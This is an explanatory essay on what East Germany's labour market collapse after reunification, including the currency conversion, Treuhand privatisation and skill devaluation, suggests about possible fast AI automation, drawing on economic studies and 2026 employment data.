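# What East Germany's labour market collapse after 1990 can and cannot tell us about fast AI automation

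## What happened to East German workers, and where AI displacement stands in 2026

East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic (GDR), was a communist state with a planned economy and about 16 million people. From 1949 it existed alongside the larger and much richer West Germany. The two countries reunified in 1990, first through a monetary union on 1 July, when the East adopted the West German currency, and then through a political union on 3 October. East German employment fell by about 35 percent in the three years after 1989. Economists call job losses like these displacement, meaning that the job or the whole firm disappears for reasons unrelated to the worker's conduct.

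AI systems already do parts of the work of programmers, designers and customer service staff, and some forecasters expect them to do far more within a few years. If that happened, many people would lose their jobs at the same time, and much of what they know would lose its market value. Something like that happened to East Germans after 1990. No country has yet lived through automation that broad and fast, so evidence on its effects has to come from other kinds of shock, and economists have documented the East German one unusually well.

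### From the open border to the Treuhand

Crowds breached the Berlin Wall on 9 November 1989. In March 1990 East Germans held their first free election since 1932 and chose a conservative, market-friendly government that was allied with Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, and wanted fast reunification. Burda and Hunt (2001) write in *From Reunification to Economic Integration*, a study of the region's first ten years in the new Germany, that by that spring the East German economy was visibly in ruins and in worse shape than even the most pessimistic CIA estimates had suggested.

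Monetary union on 1 July 1990 converted East German wages from ostmarks to deutsche marks at one to one, a rate that economists disputed at the time. Eastern workers produced about a third as much as western ones, according to an Economics Observatory article on the lessons of reunification, so eastern firms could not earn enough deutsche marks from their output to cover these wages.

Trade opened on the same day. Easterners could buy western goods with their deutsche marks, and western traders came east to sell them. Demand for eastern products slumped at home and in the other formerly communist countries, whose own economies were in trouble.

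On 3 October 1990 the eastern states joined the Federal Republic and took over its laws, courts, banking system, welfare state and system of wage bargaining. Poland and Czechoslovakia had to build such institutions themselves. Burda and Hunt credit the ready-made institutions with sparing East Germany the disorder of 1990s Russia. The transfer also brought in western trade unions, which negotiated rapid pay rises for the people who still had jobs.

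The Treuhandanstalt, or Treuhand, a public agency, took over the state firms to sell, restructure or close them. By 1994 it had dealt with nearly 12,000.

East and West Germany united less than eleven months after the Wall opened. In most countries that open up to trade, firms have some years to adjust behind tariffs or a weak currency, but East German firms had neither. Industrial production fell by two-thirds within eighteen months after the Wall opened. It would have fallen further without subsidies, which kept loss-making firms running and paid workers they had put on short hours. More than a million people, about 6 percent of East Germany's population, moved west between 1989 and 1991.

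### How large the collapse was

Burda and Hunt report that from 1989 to 1992, East Germany's gross domestic product (GDP) fell by roughly 30 percent, employment by 35 percent, and industrial value added (the value of factory output minus materials and other bought-in inputs) by more than 60 percent.

East Germany's output began to recover in 1992, but jobs did not come back with it. GDP shrank by 15.6 percent in 1990 and 22.7 percent in 1991. Together, those declines left it about 35 percent below its 1989 level. It then grew by 7.3 percent in 1992 and kept growing quickly until 1994. The share of working-age East Germans without a job still rose from 26.8 percent in 1991 to 34.0 percent in 1992 and 35.1 percent in 1993, while the share in the West stayed at 27 to 28 percent. In 1990, with the collapse already under way, 83 percent of working-age East Germans still had work, compared with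 a steady 73 percent in the West.

The employment figures are more reliable than the output figures because a count of people with jobs does not depend on prices. The GDR had no meaningful prices, and its officials had a political motive to report high production, so economists found after reunification that productivity had been far below the official numbers. Some of the measured fall in GDP therefore reflects output that had existed mainly on paper.

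Every planned economy in the region shrank after 1989, so part of East Germany's decline may have come from leaving central planning. Burda and Hunt reproduce the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development's yearly growth rates for four neighbours. Compounding those rates gives the following changes.

| Change from 1989 to 1992 | GDP | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| East Germany | about −30% | −35% |
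| Czech Republic | −15% | −9% |
| Slovakia | −22% | −13% |
| Hungary | −18% | −21% |
| Poland | −16% | −11% |

East Germany's neighbours lost between a tenth and a fifth of their jobs. East Germany lost well over a third, although it had the richest partner, the best institutions and by far the most outside money. Central planning left all five countries with uncompetitive firms, so it cannot by itself explain the difference, which has to come largely from the way East Germany joined the West.

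Living standards in East Germany rose despite mass job loss, and most people did not become poorer. Transfers from the West paid for pensions, benefits and public works, and consumption per person rose from 43 percent of the western level in 1991 to 65 percent in 1993. Over the first decade, 81 percent of easterners saw their incomes rise.

### Registered and hidden unemployment

The GDR officially had no unemployment. Burda and Hunt write in their summary that the rate was above 15 percent by 1992, but their yearly table lists 10.3 percent for 1991, 14.8 for 1992 and 15.8 for 1993. These figures are for registered unemployment, which covers the people the employment office counts as jobless.

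Hidden unemployment covers people who have no regular work but do not appear on the unemployment register. If an engineering plant loses its customers, for example, a 57-year-old machinist might take early retirement, an electrician might enrol on a retraining course, and a crane driver might join a public job scheme clearing derelict sites. A bookkeeper might keep her contract but work only a few hours a week, on what Germans call short-time work, with public money replacing part of her lost pay.

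With hidden unemployment included, the 1992 unemployment rate was 33 percent. This was 18 percentage points above the official rate, so more people were in hidden unemployment than in the official kind. Burda and Hunt treat that gap as a measure of how far the welfare system and labour market programmes cushioned the collapse in its first years. By 1998 the gap had narrowed to 7.5 points because early retirees had gradually moved into the normal pension system, which removed them from the statistics without their returning to work.

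The 15 percent figure is a reasonable guide to how many people were looking for work through the employment office. The 33 percent figure is a better guide to how many had lost a normal job, though it also includes part-timers with some real work left and older people who would soon have retired anyway. The wider figure is more useful for thinking about AI, because a government facing mass displacement would very likely use early retirement, training courses and subsidised short hours again, and its headline unemployment rate would then greatly understate the job losses.

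### AI and jobs in late 2026

No wealthy economy shows anything like this from AI. In the United States, where the evidence is richest, unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026. That figure comes from a household survey, and surveys tend to produce lower rates than the German unemployment register. In West Germany in 1992, the register rate was 6.6 percent, while an estimate using American definitions was 4.6 percent. On a comparable measure, the East German rate would have been some points below 15 percent, but still several times the American rate.

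The 4.0 percent unemployment rate makes the American labour market look slightly better than it is. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the rate fell only because people left the labour force, as Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The workforce shrank by about 178,000 in the month and by a million over the year. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics saw an economy at or near full employment that was running out of people to hire, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union saw a "low hire, low fire" market. *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (CBS News, 2026) attributes the caution about hiring to high interest rates and inflation. AI isn't needed to explain any of this. If anything, AI was supporting the job figures, since spending on data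 centres was adding jobs in construction and manufacturing.

Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs have the most direct count of AI job losses, which adds up the layoffs that companies attribute to AI. They found 208,000 from May 2023 to October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is a little more than a tenth of one percent of the about 160 million jobs on American payrolls. A fall on the East German scale would be more than 50 million jobs.

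Goldman's count misses some losses and probably includes others that AI did not cause. It leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. Goldman's modelling, which tries to capture such effects, put the net drag in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. Companies may also blame AI for cuts because it is more flattering than admitting to weak sales. The French Treasury noted in June 2026 that firms sometimes use AI as cover for redundancies with other causes. Some cuts are made to help pay for AI. Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks layoff announcements, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the jobs. The monthly figures swing so much that they can hardly reflect a steady technological process. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, a record, and for 1,265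 in October. The largest effect Goldman can measure is a gain of 319,000 construction jobs above the normal trend, tied to data centres, although that work ends when the buildings are finished.

Payroll records provide better evidence. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not measure job loss, since a highly exposed occupation may grow if AI makes its workers more productive and customers want more of what they make.

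Across all ages, the paper found no sign of widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the group most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The paper's headline figure is that employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. This gap is larger than the actual fall. Older workers show no comparable gap.

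The gap was 15 percent in the data to July 2025 and has grown since. It comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many leave. Pay has barely moved. The gap is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it for help. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors suggest that AI replaces the written-down knowledge new graduates bring and makes older staff's unwritten experience more valuable.

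AI probably explains at least part of the gap, but how much is less certain. The three economists call their findings descriptive and make no causal claim. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging in some respects before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when the economists compare occupations with similar levels of education, which could mean that something other than AI is hurting graduates, or that AI mainly affects graduate work. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it opened only for young workers, although a rate rise or a shift to remote work should also have affected older workers in the same occupations. The sample leans towards large surviving firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys, so 19 percent is probably too high for the country as a whole. Researchers have found similar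 effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in other American and British data, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford.

In France the pattern looks much the same. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, a post for the French central bank, found that since the end of 2022 permanent hires of young people have fallen more in the occupations where AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But contract terminations have also fallen, and total employment has hardly changed. Firms that use AI intensively employ about as many people as other firms.

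Evidence of AI displacement is weaker still in Canada. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of how exposed an occupation was to AI. A later Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI caused the drop in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Bank of Canada economists did find that unemployed people have had more trouble getting into highly exposed occupations, while workers in those occupations lose or leave their jobs about as often as other workers. But they measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot account for all of it.

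### One shock has happened, the other has not

East Germany lost 35 percent of its jobs in three years. AI has probably made it harder for some young people in some countries to get a first job in some occupations, but nobody has documented a fall in total employment because of it. Even Goldman's projection, reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), is about a quarter of the East German figure. That projection counts everyone who loses a job, including the many who would find another, whereas the East German figure is the net fall in employment.

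The calm labour market of 2026 is weak evidence about later years. Only a quarter of American business establishments used AI by late 2026, and the French Treasury cites modest adoption as one reason studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. Goldman's economists also found that companies have historically concentrated their automation layoffs in downturns. There has been no recession since ChatGPT appeared, so a shock could still come, and it could be abrupt.

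AI displacement would have to take a different form from the one in current payroll data to resemble East Germany's. East German plants closed and put people out of work who had been there for decades, whereas American and French firms are keeping their staff and leaving entry-level posts unfilled. The East German evidence is mostly about people who lost established jobs, so it is of little use for understanding graduates who never got one. It becomes relevant if firms move from hiring less to laying people off.

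If AI removed jobs at something like the scale and speed seen in East Germany, the cause of each East German finding would determine whether it held again. An AI shock would not bring a new currency, so there would be no reason to expect the effects of converting wages one-for-one into Deutschmarks to recur. But when thousands of people in one town lose the same kind of job in the same year, the effects might well be similar whatever destroyed the jobs. The comparison therefore has to begin with why East German firms shed so many workers so quickly.

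## Why so many jobs disappeared at once

Most later research starts from an explanation published in 1991, while the collapse was still going on. The economists George Akerlof, Andrew Rose, Janet Yellen and Helga Hessenius argued that falling prices and rising wages had left most East German firms losing money on whatever they made. George Perry summarised their findings in a newspaper article, *Wage Subsidies Could Aid Unification of Germany*. After monetary union in July 1990, the prices that eastern producers received fell by close to 50 percent. Wages had begun to rise early that year and kept rising. By late 1990 the ratio of wages to producer prices had nearly tripled, without a matching rise in output per worker.

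Suppose a plant sold a pump for 100 ostmarks in 1989 and spent 40 of them on wages. The pump is invented, but the changes in its price and wages match the measured ones. After monetary union, the pump sells for 50 deutsche marks. Without a pay rise, wages would still be 40 marks, or 80 percent of the price. But pay rises by a little less than half, to 58 marks per pump, so the plant loses 8 marks on each pump even before buying steel.

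### The conversion rate

Before the currency union, a deutsche mark cost up to seven ostmarks on the black market. A more relevant figure for firms is the cost of earning a deutsche mark from exports, which was about four ostmarks' worth of resources (Dornbusch and Wolf, 1994, *East German Economic Reconstruction*). At a conversion rate of one for one, a firm with unchanged costs would have spent about four deutsche marks to earn one.

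Many inputs became cheaper once western suppliers could deliver them, but labour became much more expensive. Sinn's *Germany's Economic Unification* reports that hourly wage costs in eastern manufacturing jumped from about 7 percent of the western level to 37 percent within the year of reunification, because of the currency conversion and some early pay deals.

Officials knew the risk. The Bundesbank, West Germany's central bank, pressed for two ostmarks to the deutsche mark. *The Travails of Unification* (Maier, 2010) records that the government's Council of Economic Advisers warned publicly against the one-for-one plan two days after Kohl adopted it. But 350,000 East Germans had moved west in the last quarter of 1989 alone, and advisers at the economics ministry thought it more urgent to prevent mass migration. The one-for-one rate also looked reasonable because it put eastern wages at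 about a third of western wages, in line with eastern output per worker. Manufacturing, however, was much weaker than that average.

### Wage bargaining without owners

Employers normally resist pay increases because they have to live with the result, but in East Germany hardly anyone on the employers' side had to. Perry describes socialist managers who had neither the skill nor the incentive to hold wages down. According to Sinn, few eastern firms had private owners by the main round of talks in 1991. Western employers' associations negotiated for these firms, and western unions advised the newly founded eastern ones. Both western groups had a reason to prevent the east from becoming a low-wage region. The two sides agreed to raise eastern pay to the western level in as little as five years.

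In Dornbusch and Wolf's account, the unions wanted to limit competition from cheap eastern labour, and the government could not credibly refuse to support the people who lost their jobs as a result. High wages and mass unemployment followed almost automatically. Many eastern firms later left the employers' associations to escape the wage agreements, and eastern manufacturing wages stopped rising at about 72 percent of the western level.

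Eastern labour costs became extremely high relative to productivity by international standards. Dornbusch and Wolf (1992), in *Economic Transition in Eastern Germany*, estimate that an hour of eastern manufacturing labour in 1991 cost 66 percent as much as an American hour, while output per worker across the eastern economy was 23 percent of the American level. For South Korea the figures were 26 and 33 percent.

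### Lost customers

Between 1985 and 1988, 71 percent of East German exports went to other members of the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, the communist trade bloc. After monetary union these customers had to pay in deutsche marks, which they did not have. Exporters could not simply switch to western buyers. Maier points out that East Germany had become the bloc's supplier of machine tools, which West Germany also made.

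The loss of the home market mattered even more. In Dornbusch and Wolf's 1994 figures, East German consumption rose from 155 billion deutsche marks in 1989 to 182 billion in 1991, at constant prices. Total exports rose too, partly because the government backed sales to the East with credits and guarantees. But imports rose from 63 to 206 billion, more than the region's whole GDP. Easterners' money went to western producers. In some lines of retail trade, imports reached 90 percent of sales soon after the border opened.

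Akerlof and his colleagues expected customers to return as eastern goods improved, and some brands, such as the East German sparkling wine Rotkäppchen, were recovering by the early 1990s. The economists worried more about costs, which would still be too high after customers returned.

### How few firms could survive

A firm can keep operating for a while without covering its fixed costs, such as loan repayments, because it owes them whether or not it produces anything. Variable costs, such as wages, materials and energy, stop when production stops, so a firm whose sales do not cover even these loses less by shutting down than by staying open.

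Akerlof and his colleagues estimated that only 8 percent of workers were in firms that could cover their variable costs at 1991 wages. Other economists quote different numbers from the same research. *What kind of shock was it* (Burda 2007) cites it as finding that about 20 percent of industry was competitive at the one-for-one rate. *The Big Sell* (Mergele, Hennicke and Lubczyk 2023) reports that production costs exceeded revenue at all but one of 183 major exporting enterprises. The figures probably differ because the 20 percent reflects only the conversion rate, the 8 percent also reflects the pay rises, and the test of the 183 enterprises compared 1989 costs with what their exports would fetch on the market. Even if 20 percent of East German industry was competitive, the other four-fifths was not.

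In the second half of 1990, East German manufacturing wages came to 138 percent of value added, the money a firm has left after paying for its materials. In chemicals the figure was 211 percent. Such firms could keep operating only if someone else paid their bills, and from July 1990 the Treuhand did.

### What the Treuhand did with the firms

The Treuhand agency started with about 8,000 firms, 45,000 plants and 4.1 million workers, roughly half of everyone employed in East Germany. *Privatization and its labour market effects in Eastern Germany* (Kühl, 1994), a paper for the International Labour Organization, tracks these jobs through five surveys of firms. In 1991, 84 percent of the 3,425 Treuhand firms with accounts made a loss. In precision engineering and optics, wages alone were 105 percent of sales.

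The law required the Treuhand to privatise firms as fast as possible and to close those that could not compete. The agency split up the big conglomerates, asked each new firm for a business plan and negotiated with buyers over the price and the jobs and investment they would promise. It in effect paid some buyers to take firms, because it cancelled old debts, put in fresh capital and covered the cost of cleaning up pollution.

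The agency's sales and closures explain less of the job loss than one might expect from its reputation (only a tenth of East Germans think it succeeded). By April 1991, when the agency had only begun to sell its firms, their workforce had already fallen from about 4.1 million to 2.65 million. Two years later, the firms it still owned and those it had sold together employed just under 1.4 million. About 2.7 million jobs had gone, more than half of them by April 1991, although some of the workers had moved to jobs elsewhere.

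By May 1993 the Treuhand had closed, or was in the process of closing, 2,702 firms with 303,700 employees. That is about a ninth of the jobs lost, though many of the firms had probably shrunk before they closed. Most of the lost jobs were at firms that stayed open. Managers cut staff to make a firm saleable, and the new owners cut again, on average by 20 to 30 percent. Buyers had promised 1.46 million jobs by May 1993, but the contracts backed only 58 percent of these with penalties.

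The Treuhand shut at the end of 1994 with a loss of 256 billion deutsche marks. Mergele and colleagues count almost 60 percent of its firms as sold and about 30 percent as liquidated. The chart in the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Treuhandanstalt und Wirtschaftsumbau* (2020) shows 53 percent sold, 30 percent closed and 13 percent returned to former owners.

A better agency might have saved many more jobs. Mergele and colleagues tested part of that idea by comparing the firms the Treuhand sold with the ones it would have sold if it had ranked them only by output per worker. Ten-year survival rates were about the same. The Berlin headquarters did better than the simple ranking, while the regional branches did worse. Firms with West German owners also survived longer than those with local owners, which counts against the popular suspicion that western companies bought eastern rivals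 to shut them. But the test takes the fast sale as given, so it cannot settle Maier's complaint that selling conglomerates in pieces may have destroyed working networks of suppliers, or show how many firms would have survived with ten years of support.

### Unit labour costs worked through

Unit labour cost is the wage divided by output per worker. Relative unit labour cost is the eastern wage as a share of the western wage, divided by eastern productivity as a share of western productivity. At 1.00, the labour cost of a unit of output is the same in East and West. Burda and Hunt give the figures needed for this calculation in a table on how far the East had caught up. They also list a second productivity series, by sector, which produces a different result.

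| Year | Eastern wage (% of western) | Productivity, main series (%) | Relative unit labour cost | Productivity, sector series (%) | Relative unit labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 50 | 44 | 1.14 | 34.6 | 1.45 |
| 1992 | 65 | 57 | 1.14 | 48.3 | 1.35 |
| 2000 | 73 | 73 | 1.00 | 68.5 | 1.07 |

In 1991, labour for a unit of output cost 45 percent more in the East than in the West according to the sector series, and 14 percent more according to the main series. The main series counts all of Berlin as eastern when measuring productivity but West Berlin as western when measuring wages, so West Berlin's richer firms raise the figure for eastern output without raising the figure for eastern pay. It also values output at 1995 prices. The sector series counts Berlin as western and uses each year's prices, which suit this comparison better because firms pay wages out of what they actually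 earn.

The gap was even wider in manufacturing. Eastern manufacturing workers produced 18 percent as much as western ones in 1991, while their wages were 43 percent of the western level, according to Dornbusch and Wolf's 1992 paper. Labour therefore cost about 2.4 times as much per unit of output as in the west.

By 2000 the disadvantage seems to have almost vanished, although Sinn still puts eastern unit labour costs at 20 to 30 percent above western ones around that time. Part of the improvement is an illusion, because the averages include only firms that still exist. For example, if two plants of equal size both pay 50 per worker, and one produces 60 per worker and the other 28, average output is 44 and unit labour cost is 50/44, or 1.14. If the weaker plant closes, unit labour cost falls to 50/60, or 0.83, although nobody took a pay cut or became more productive, and half the workers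 have lost their jobs. Burda and Hunt attribute a large part of the East's productivity growth to firms laying off their less productive workers. Some firms cut 80 to 90 percent of their staff. New machinery and better organisation account for much of the rest, but the averages don't separate these gains from the effect of layoffs.

### Wages, old plants or lost demand

Sinn argues most firmly that wages were the main cause. East Germans, he writes, "priced themselves out of the market", and manufacturing lost 80 percent of its jobs. His best evidence is the Czech Republic, which began in much the same condition, devalued its currency sharply, kept wages low and lost far fewer jobs. But Burda and Hunt note that the cheap currency let Czech firms put off restructuring and helped fill the banks with bad loans, which ended in a crisis in 1996–97.

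The timing fits Sinn's view less well. Value added in industry fell from 34.8 billion deutsche marks in the first quarter of 1990 to 15.0 billion in the third, and to 9.5 billion a year later, according to Dornbusch and Wolf's quarterly figures. Nearly 80 percent of the fall came before the 1991 wage agreements. By then the conversion and the early pay rises had made labour much more expensive, but buyers had also abandoned eastern products within weeks.

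A lower conversion rate might not have helped for long. Dornbusch and Wolf argued in 1992 that the unions and the closeness of West Germany would have pushed wages to the same level anyway, with more inflation.

Wages were too high for eastern firms, as Sinn says, but the firms were so far behind that no wage people would accept could have saved most of the jobs. Akerlof and his colleagues, who wanted the state to subsidise eastern wages, calculated that it would have to pay 75 percent of hourly labour costs to make 75 to 80 percent of the existing jobs viable. Eastern pay was then about half the western level, so without the subsidy firms could have afforded only about an eighth of a western wage. Few people would have accepted that, because German social assistance guaranteed a family of four about 45 percent of the average western wage without any work, and easterners could take a train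 to West Germany to look for better-paid jobs.

Most plausibly, outdated plants and products made the collapse possible, and the sudden opening of the market, with wages converted into Deutschmarks at one to one, triggered it. The 1991 wage agreements then made it much less likely that firms would recover or that new ones would hire the people who had lost their jobs.

### Was it a skill shock?

Few East German workers lacked training. In 1990, 3 percent of eastern men and 6 percent of eastern women in Burda and Hunt's sample had only general schooling, compared with 11 and 19 percent in the West. Sampling exaggerates the difference, but it remains when only German citizens are compared.

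Pay is the better test, because it reflects what employers thought these workers were worth. In 1990 easterners working in the East earned about 55 percent less than westerners of the same age, education and type of job. In 1991 eastern men working in the West earned only about 22 percent less than comparable westerners, and by 1999 that gap had closed. The sample is small, and those who went west were probably more able or more determined than average. Still, the difference between the two gaps is so large that most of the eastern shortfall must have come from the machines, products and management of eastern workplaces rather than from the workers.

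For most workers, the shock hit the employer first. A machinist could mill a part as well in 1991 as in 1989, but the plant could no longer sell it. Managers are the clearest exception. Under central planning, a good manager was someone who could get hold of scarce supplies, and Dornbusch and Wolf judge that this skill lost nearly all its value in a market.

### Does the squeeze carry over to AI?

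In East Germany, output collapsed along with jobs. AI displacement would largely differ, because an employer can thrive while its workers' skills become cheap to replace. A firm that automates can produce as much as before, or more, with fewer people.

An eastern plant could keep a worker if the price of the product, minus materials, covered the wages paid to make it. For a pump that sold for 50 marks and used 30 marks of materials, the plant could afford 20 marks in wages. If pay had fallen to that level, the job would have been safe for as long as the price held, and better machines would have raised the wage the plant could afford year by year.

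For automation, suppose a piece of work takes a person H hours at a labour cost of w per hour. With AI it still takes h hours of instructing and checking, plus a machine cost of a, which includes a share of the cost of setting the system up. The firm saves money by switching when

a + h × w < H × w, or equivalently w > a / (H − h).

The right-hand side is the break-even wage. Anyone who costs more than that is more expensive than the machine. Suppose a clerk costs €40 an hour and takes one hour to write a report. With AI, a person spends 12 minutes checking the report, so H is 1 and h is 0.2. In this illustration, the machine cost starts at €40 per report and falls by 30 percent a year.

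| Year | Machine cost per report | Break-even wage per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €40.00 | €50.00 |
| 1 | €28.00 | €35.00 |
| 2 | €19.60 | €24.50 |
| 3 | €13.72 | €17.15 |

At €40 the clerk loses the work in year 1. Cutting pay by a quarter, to €30, delays the loss by one year, and cutting it by half, to €20, delays it by two. In general, cutting pay by a share s delays the switch by about ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − d) years, where d is the yearly fall in machine cost. The faster the machine's cost falls, the shorter the delay. In East Germany a large enough pay cut could in principle have saved a job for good, because the price workers had to match was not falling by a third every year.

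Wages would matter more if the machine cost stopped falling, for instance because AI suppliers raised their prices, or if checking took nearly as long as doing the work. With 54 minutes of checking instead of 12, the break-even wage in year 1 would be €280 and the clerk's job would be safe. Much current office work may be closer to that case than to the one in the table.

Job losses also depend on sales. In the example, a report needs a fifth of the labour it used to, so the firm would have to sell five times as many reports to keep all its clerks. Few products would sell that much more, but any growth in sales saves some jobs. In East Germany, falling sales destroyed jobs. The automating firm also profits from the change. By year 3 it saves about €18 on every €40 report, which could fund severance or training if the owners shared it or the state taxed it. Most eastern firms made losses,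 so the money to support their former workers had to come from West Germany.

Firms that are slow to adopt AI could still face something close to the East German squeeze. If competitors use AI to sell bookkeeping at half the price, a firm that does it by hand will lose customers, and its prices will fall while its wages stay the same. National output would meanwhile rise, but in a town that depended on such firms, output and jobs could fall together, as they did in East Germany.

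## How much of workers' skill lost its value

Most East German workers kept their abilities after 1990, but employers paid very differently for them. Economists use the term "skill obsolescence" for a fall in the market value of what a worker already knows. In East Germany it hurt older workers most, because they had spent decades learning how to get things done in a planned economy.

### Putting a price on a skill

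Nobody can observe the skills of millions of people, so economists work backwards from pay. They take a large sample of workers and estimate how much more people earn for each extra year of work and for each qualification, comparing workers who are otherwise alike. In its simplest form the equation looks like this:

log(wage) = a + b × years of experience + c × qualification

One more year of experience adds roughly 100 × b percent to pay. Economists call b the return to experience and c the return to the qualification. If b drops after some event, employers have started to pay less for experience.

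Suppose each year of work added 1 percent to pay in 1989 and nothing in 1990. A fitter with 30 years' experience would have earned about 35 percent more than a beginner in 1989, but the same as a beginner in 1990. His 1990 wage would be about a quarter lower than if experience still raised pay as it did in 1989, while the beginner would have lost nothing. A general pay rise would not change this result, because it would lift both wages.

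Wage data alone can't show whether pay fell because a skill had become useless, because too many people offered it, or because employers distrusted it. The data also cover only people with jobs. East German planners set the 1989 wages, and the economists Franz and Steiner describe the conventional view that pay in the GDR varied little between workers, for ideological reasons. Some qualifications may therefore have been worth more than the planners paid for them.

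### What a year of socialist experience was worth

Gathmann (2005), in *The Skill Loss of Older East Germans after Unification*, applied this method to a German survey that interviews the same people every year, using data from 1990 to 2001. She split each person's working life into the years before and after reunification and estimated a separate return for each period.

Years worked in the GDR made no measurable difference to men's pay after 1990. For women they made a small difference or none, depending on what else the estimate took into account. The results were similar at every level of education. But years worked after reunification raised pay a great deal, especially the first four, after which the return fell to about a sixth of its early level. The estimate of the early return is too high, since people who worked without a break after 1990 were probably more employable to begin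 with. When Gathmann adjusted for lasting differences between people, the return was about 30 percent lower.

She then asked what experienced workers would have earned in 1990 if the Wall had still fallen but employers had kept paying for experience at the 1989 rate. By this measure, among workers with 35 or more years of experience, women had lost 23 percent of their earning power and men almost 30 percent. These figures are approximate because she calculated them from the logarithms of wages. People with shorter careers lost less.

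The loss is measured against that imagined wage. Because eastern pay was rising fast, a man could earn more in 1991 than in 1989 and still have lost much of what his experience used to add to his pay.

Gathmann answers the objection that planners had overpaid older workers by noting that experience raised pay less in East Germany in 1989 than in West Germany. A harder problem is that almost everyone in the GDR worked without interruption, so a person's years of experience nearly equalled their age minus their schooling. The data therefore cannot show whether employers saw no use in socialist experience or avoided older people.

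Later research also suggests that obsolete socialist know-how only partly explains why eastern workers' experience was worth less. *The East German Wage Structure after Transition* compares men working full-time in private firms in East and West Germany. Almost 20 years after reunification, a year of experience still raised pay by less in the East, especially for highly skilled men. The same was true of men who had started work after the planned economy ended and so had no socialist experience. Eastern jobs may have taught people less, or eastern employers may have had less use for what they learned.

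In *Human capital, job tasks and technology in East Germany after reunification*, Spitz-Oener (2007) compared the tasks workers did in East and West Germany. Soon after reunification, jobs in the two regions involved very similar tasks, and older and younger workers did not differ much in this respect. The largest gap was in computer use. This counts against the idea that older easterners did a fundamentally different kind of work, though people can do the same task with very different machines and at very different speeds.

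The wage figures probably understate how badly older people fared as a group, because those who left work have no wage. Among people with jobs, older easterners' pay grew about as fast as younger people's after 1991. Gathmann also estimated wages with people without work included, on the strong assumption that they would all have earned less than the typical worker. In that estimate, younger people caught up with the West faster than older people, and the gap between the youngest and oldest groups in how far they had caught up more than doubled during the 1990s.

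### Why certificates held up better

Workers with formal qualifications still earned more after 1990. In Gathmann's data, men with vocational training earned about 15 percent more than men without it, and men with a university degree almost 60 percent more. For women, the differences were about 36 and 93 percent. Part of the difference arose because qualified people worked in better-paid occupations and industries. But even among men in the same broad occupation and industry, those with a degree earned about 27 percent more.

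Employers went on paying for diplomas after they had stopped paying for years of service. The returns were measured after 1990, so they don't show that a diploma kept exactly its old value.

Mayer, Diewald and Solga (1997), in *Social Change and Transformation*, base their explanation on how Germany trains people. Both German states had kept the older tradition of training workers for a defined occupation and certifying them in it. The unification treaty recognised most of the eastern certificates. A western company that took over a plant in Saxony could look at an electrician's papers and know roughly what he had learned. Even if his skills were out of date, retraining him was usually cheaper than starting with somebody else. A worker who had spent 25 years keeping an old production line running with improvised parts had no comparable document for that experience.

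If this explanation is right, people in jobs without a certificate should have done worst. Mayer and colleagues checked this with life histories of 2,323 East Germans, about half of whom also answered a follow-up survey in 1993. Managers and unskilled workers most often lost their position, and neither job required a particular certificate. People with no vocational qualification had the highest risk of unemployment, and university graduates had the lowest.

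About two-thirds of former managers lost their position, but few became unemployed. *Transitions to post-communism in East Germany* (Mayer 1999) describes this combination as one of the study's unexpected results. Most of the old elite held degrees (Solga and Mayer 2010, *Umbrüche und Kontinuitäten*). Knowing how to run a socialist enterprise was worth little, but a degree still got a person another job.

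The public sector also explains some of the stability, because it was the largest employer and dismissed few people. Teachers and nurses often kept both their certificates and their jobs. Certificates protected older people less. In 1990, lower returns to education cut the pay of men aged 45 to 54 by about 15 percent relative to men aged 25 to 34, and the pay of women by about 20 percent. Gathmann suggests that employers may have treated age as a sign that someone would adapt slowly.

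A certificate was worth most in the occupation it named. Solga, Diewald and Goedicke (2000) explain in *Arbeitsmarktmobilität und die Umstrukturierung des ostdeutschen Beschäftigungssystems* that certificate systems like Germany's make it easier to change firms but riskier to change occupation. An electrician can take the certificate to another employer, but it is of little use if they have to become a security guard.

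In *Changes in Occupational Demand Structure and their Impact on Individual Wages*, Fedorets (2011) estimated how much changing occupation reduced the wages of eastern men who had finished an apprenticeship in the GDR and stayed in the East. In a simple comparison, those who had changed occupation earned 9 percent less in 1991–92 and under 4 percent less in 1998–99. This understates the loss for men who had no choice, because others changed to take a better job. Fedorets therefore concentrated on changes she could predict from how small a man's original occupation was in West Germany and how high its unemployment was in the East. The estimated loss was then about 30 percent in 1991–92 and around 18 percent in 1998–99.

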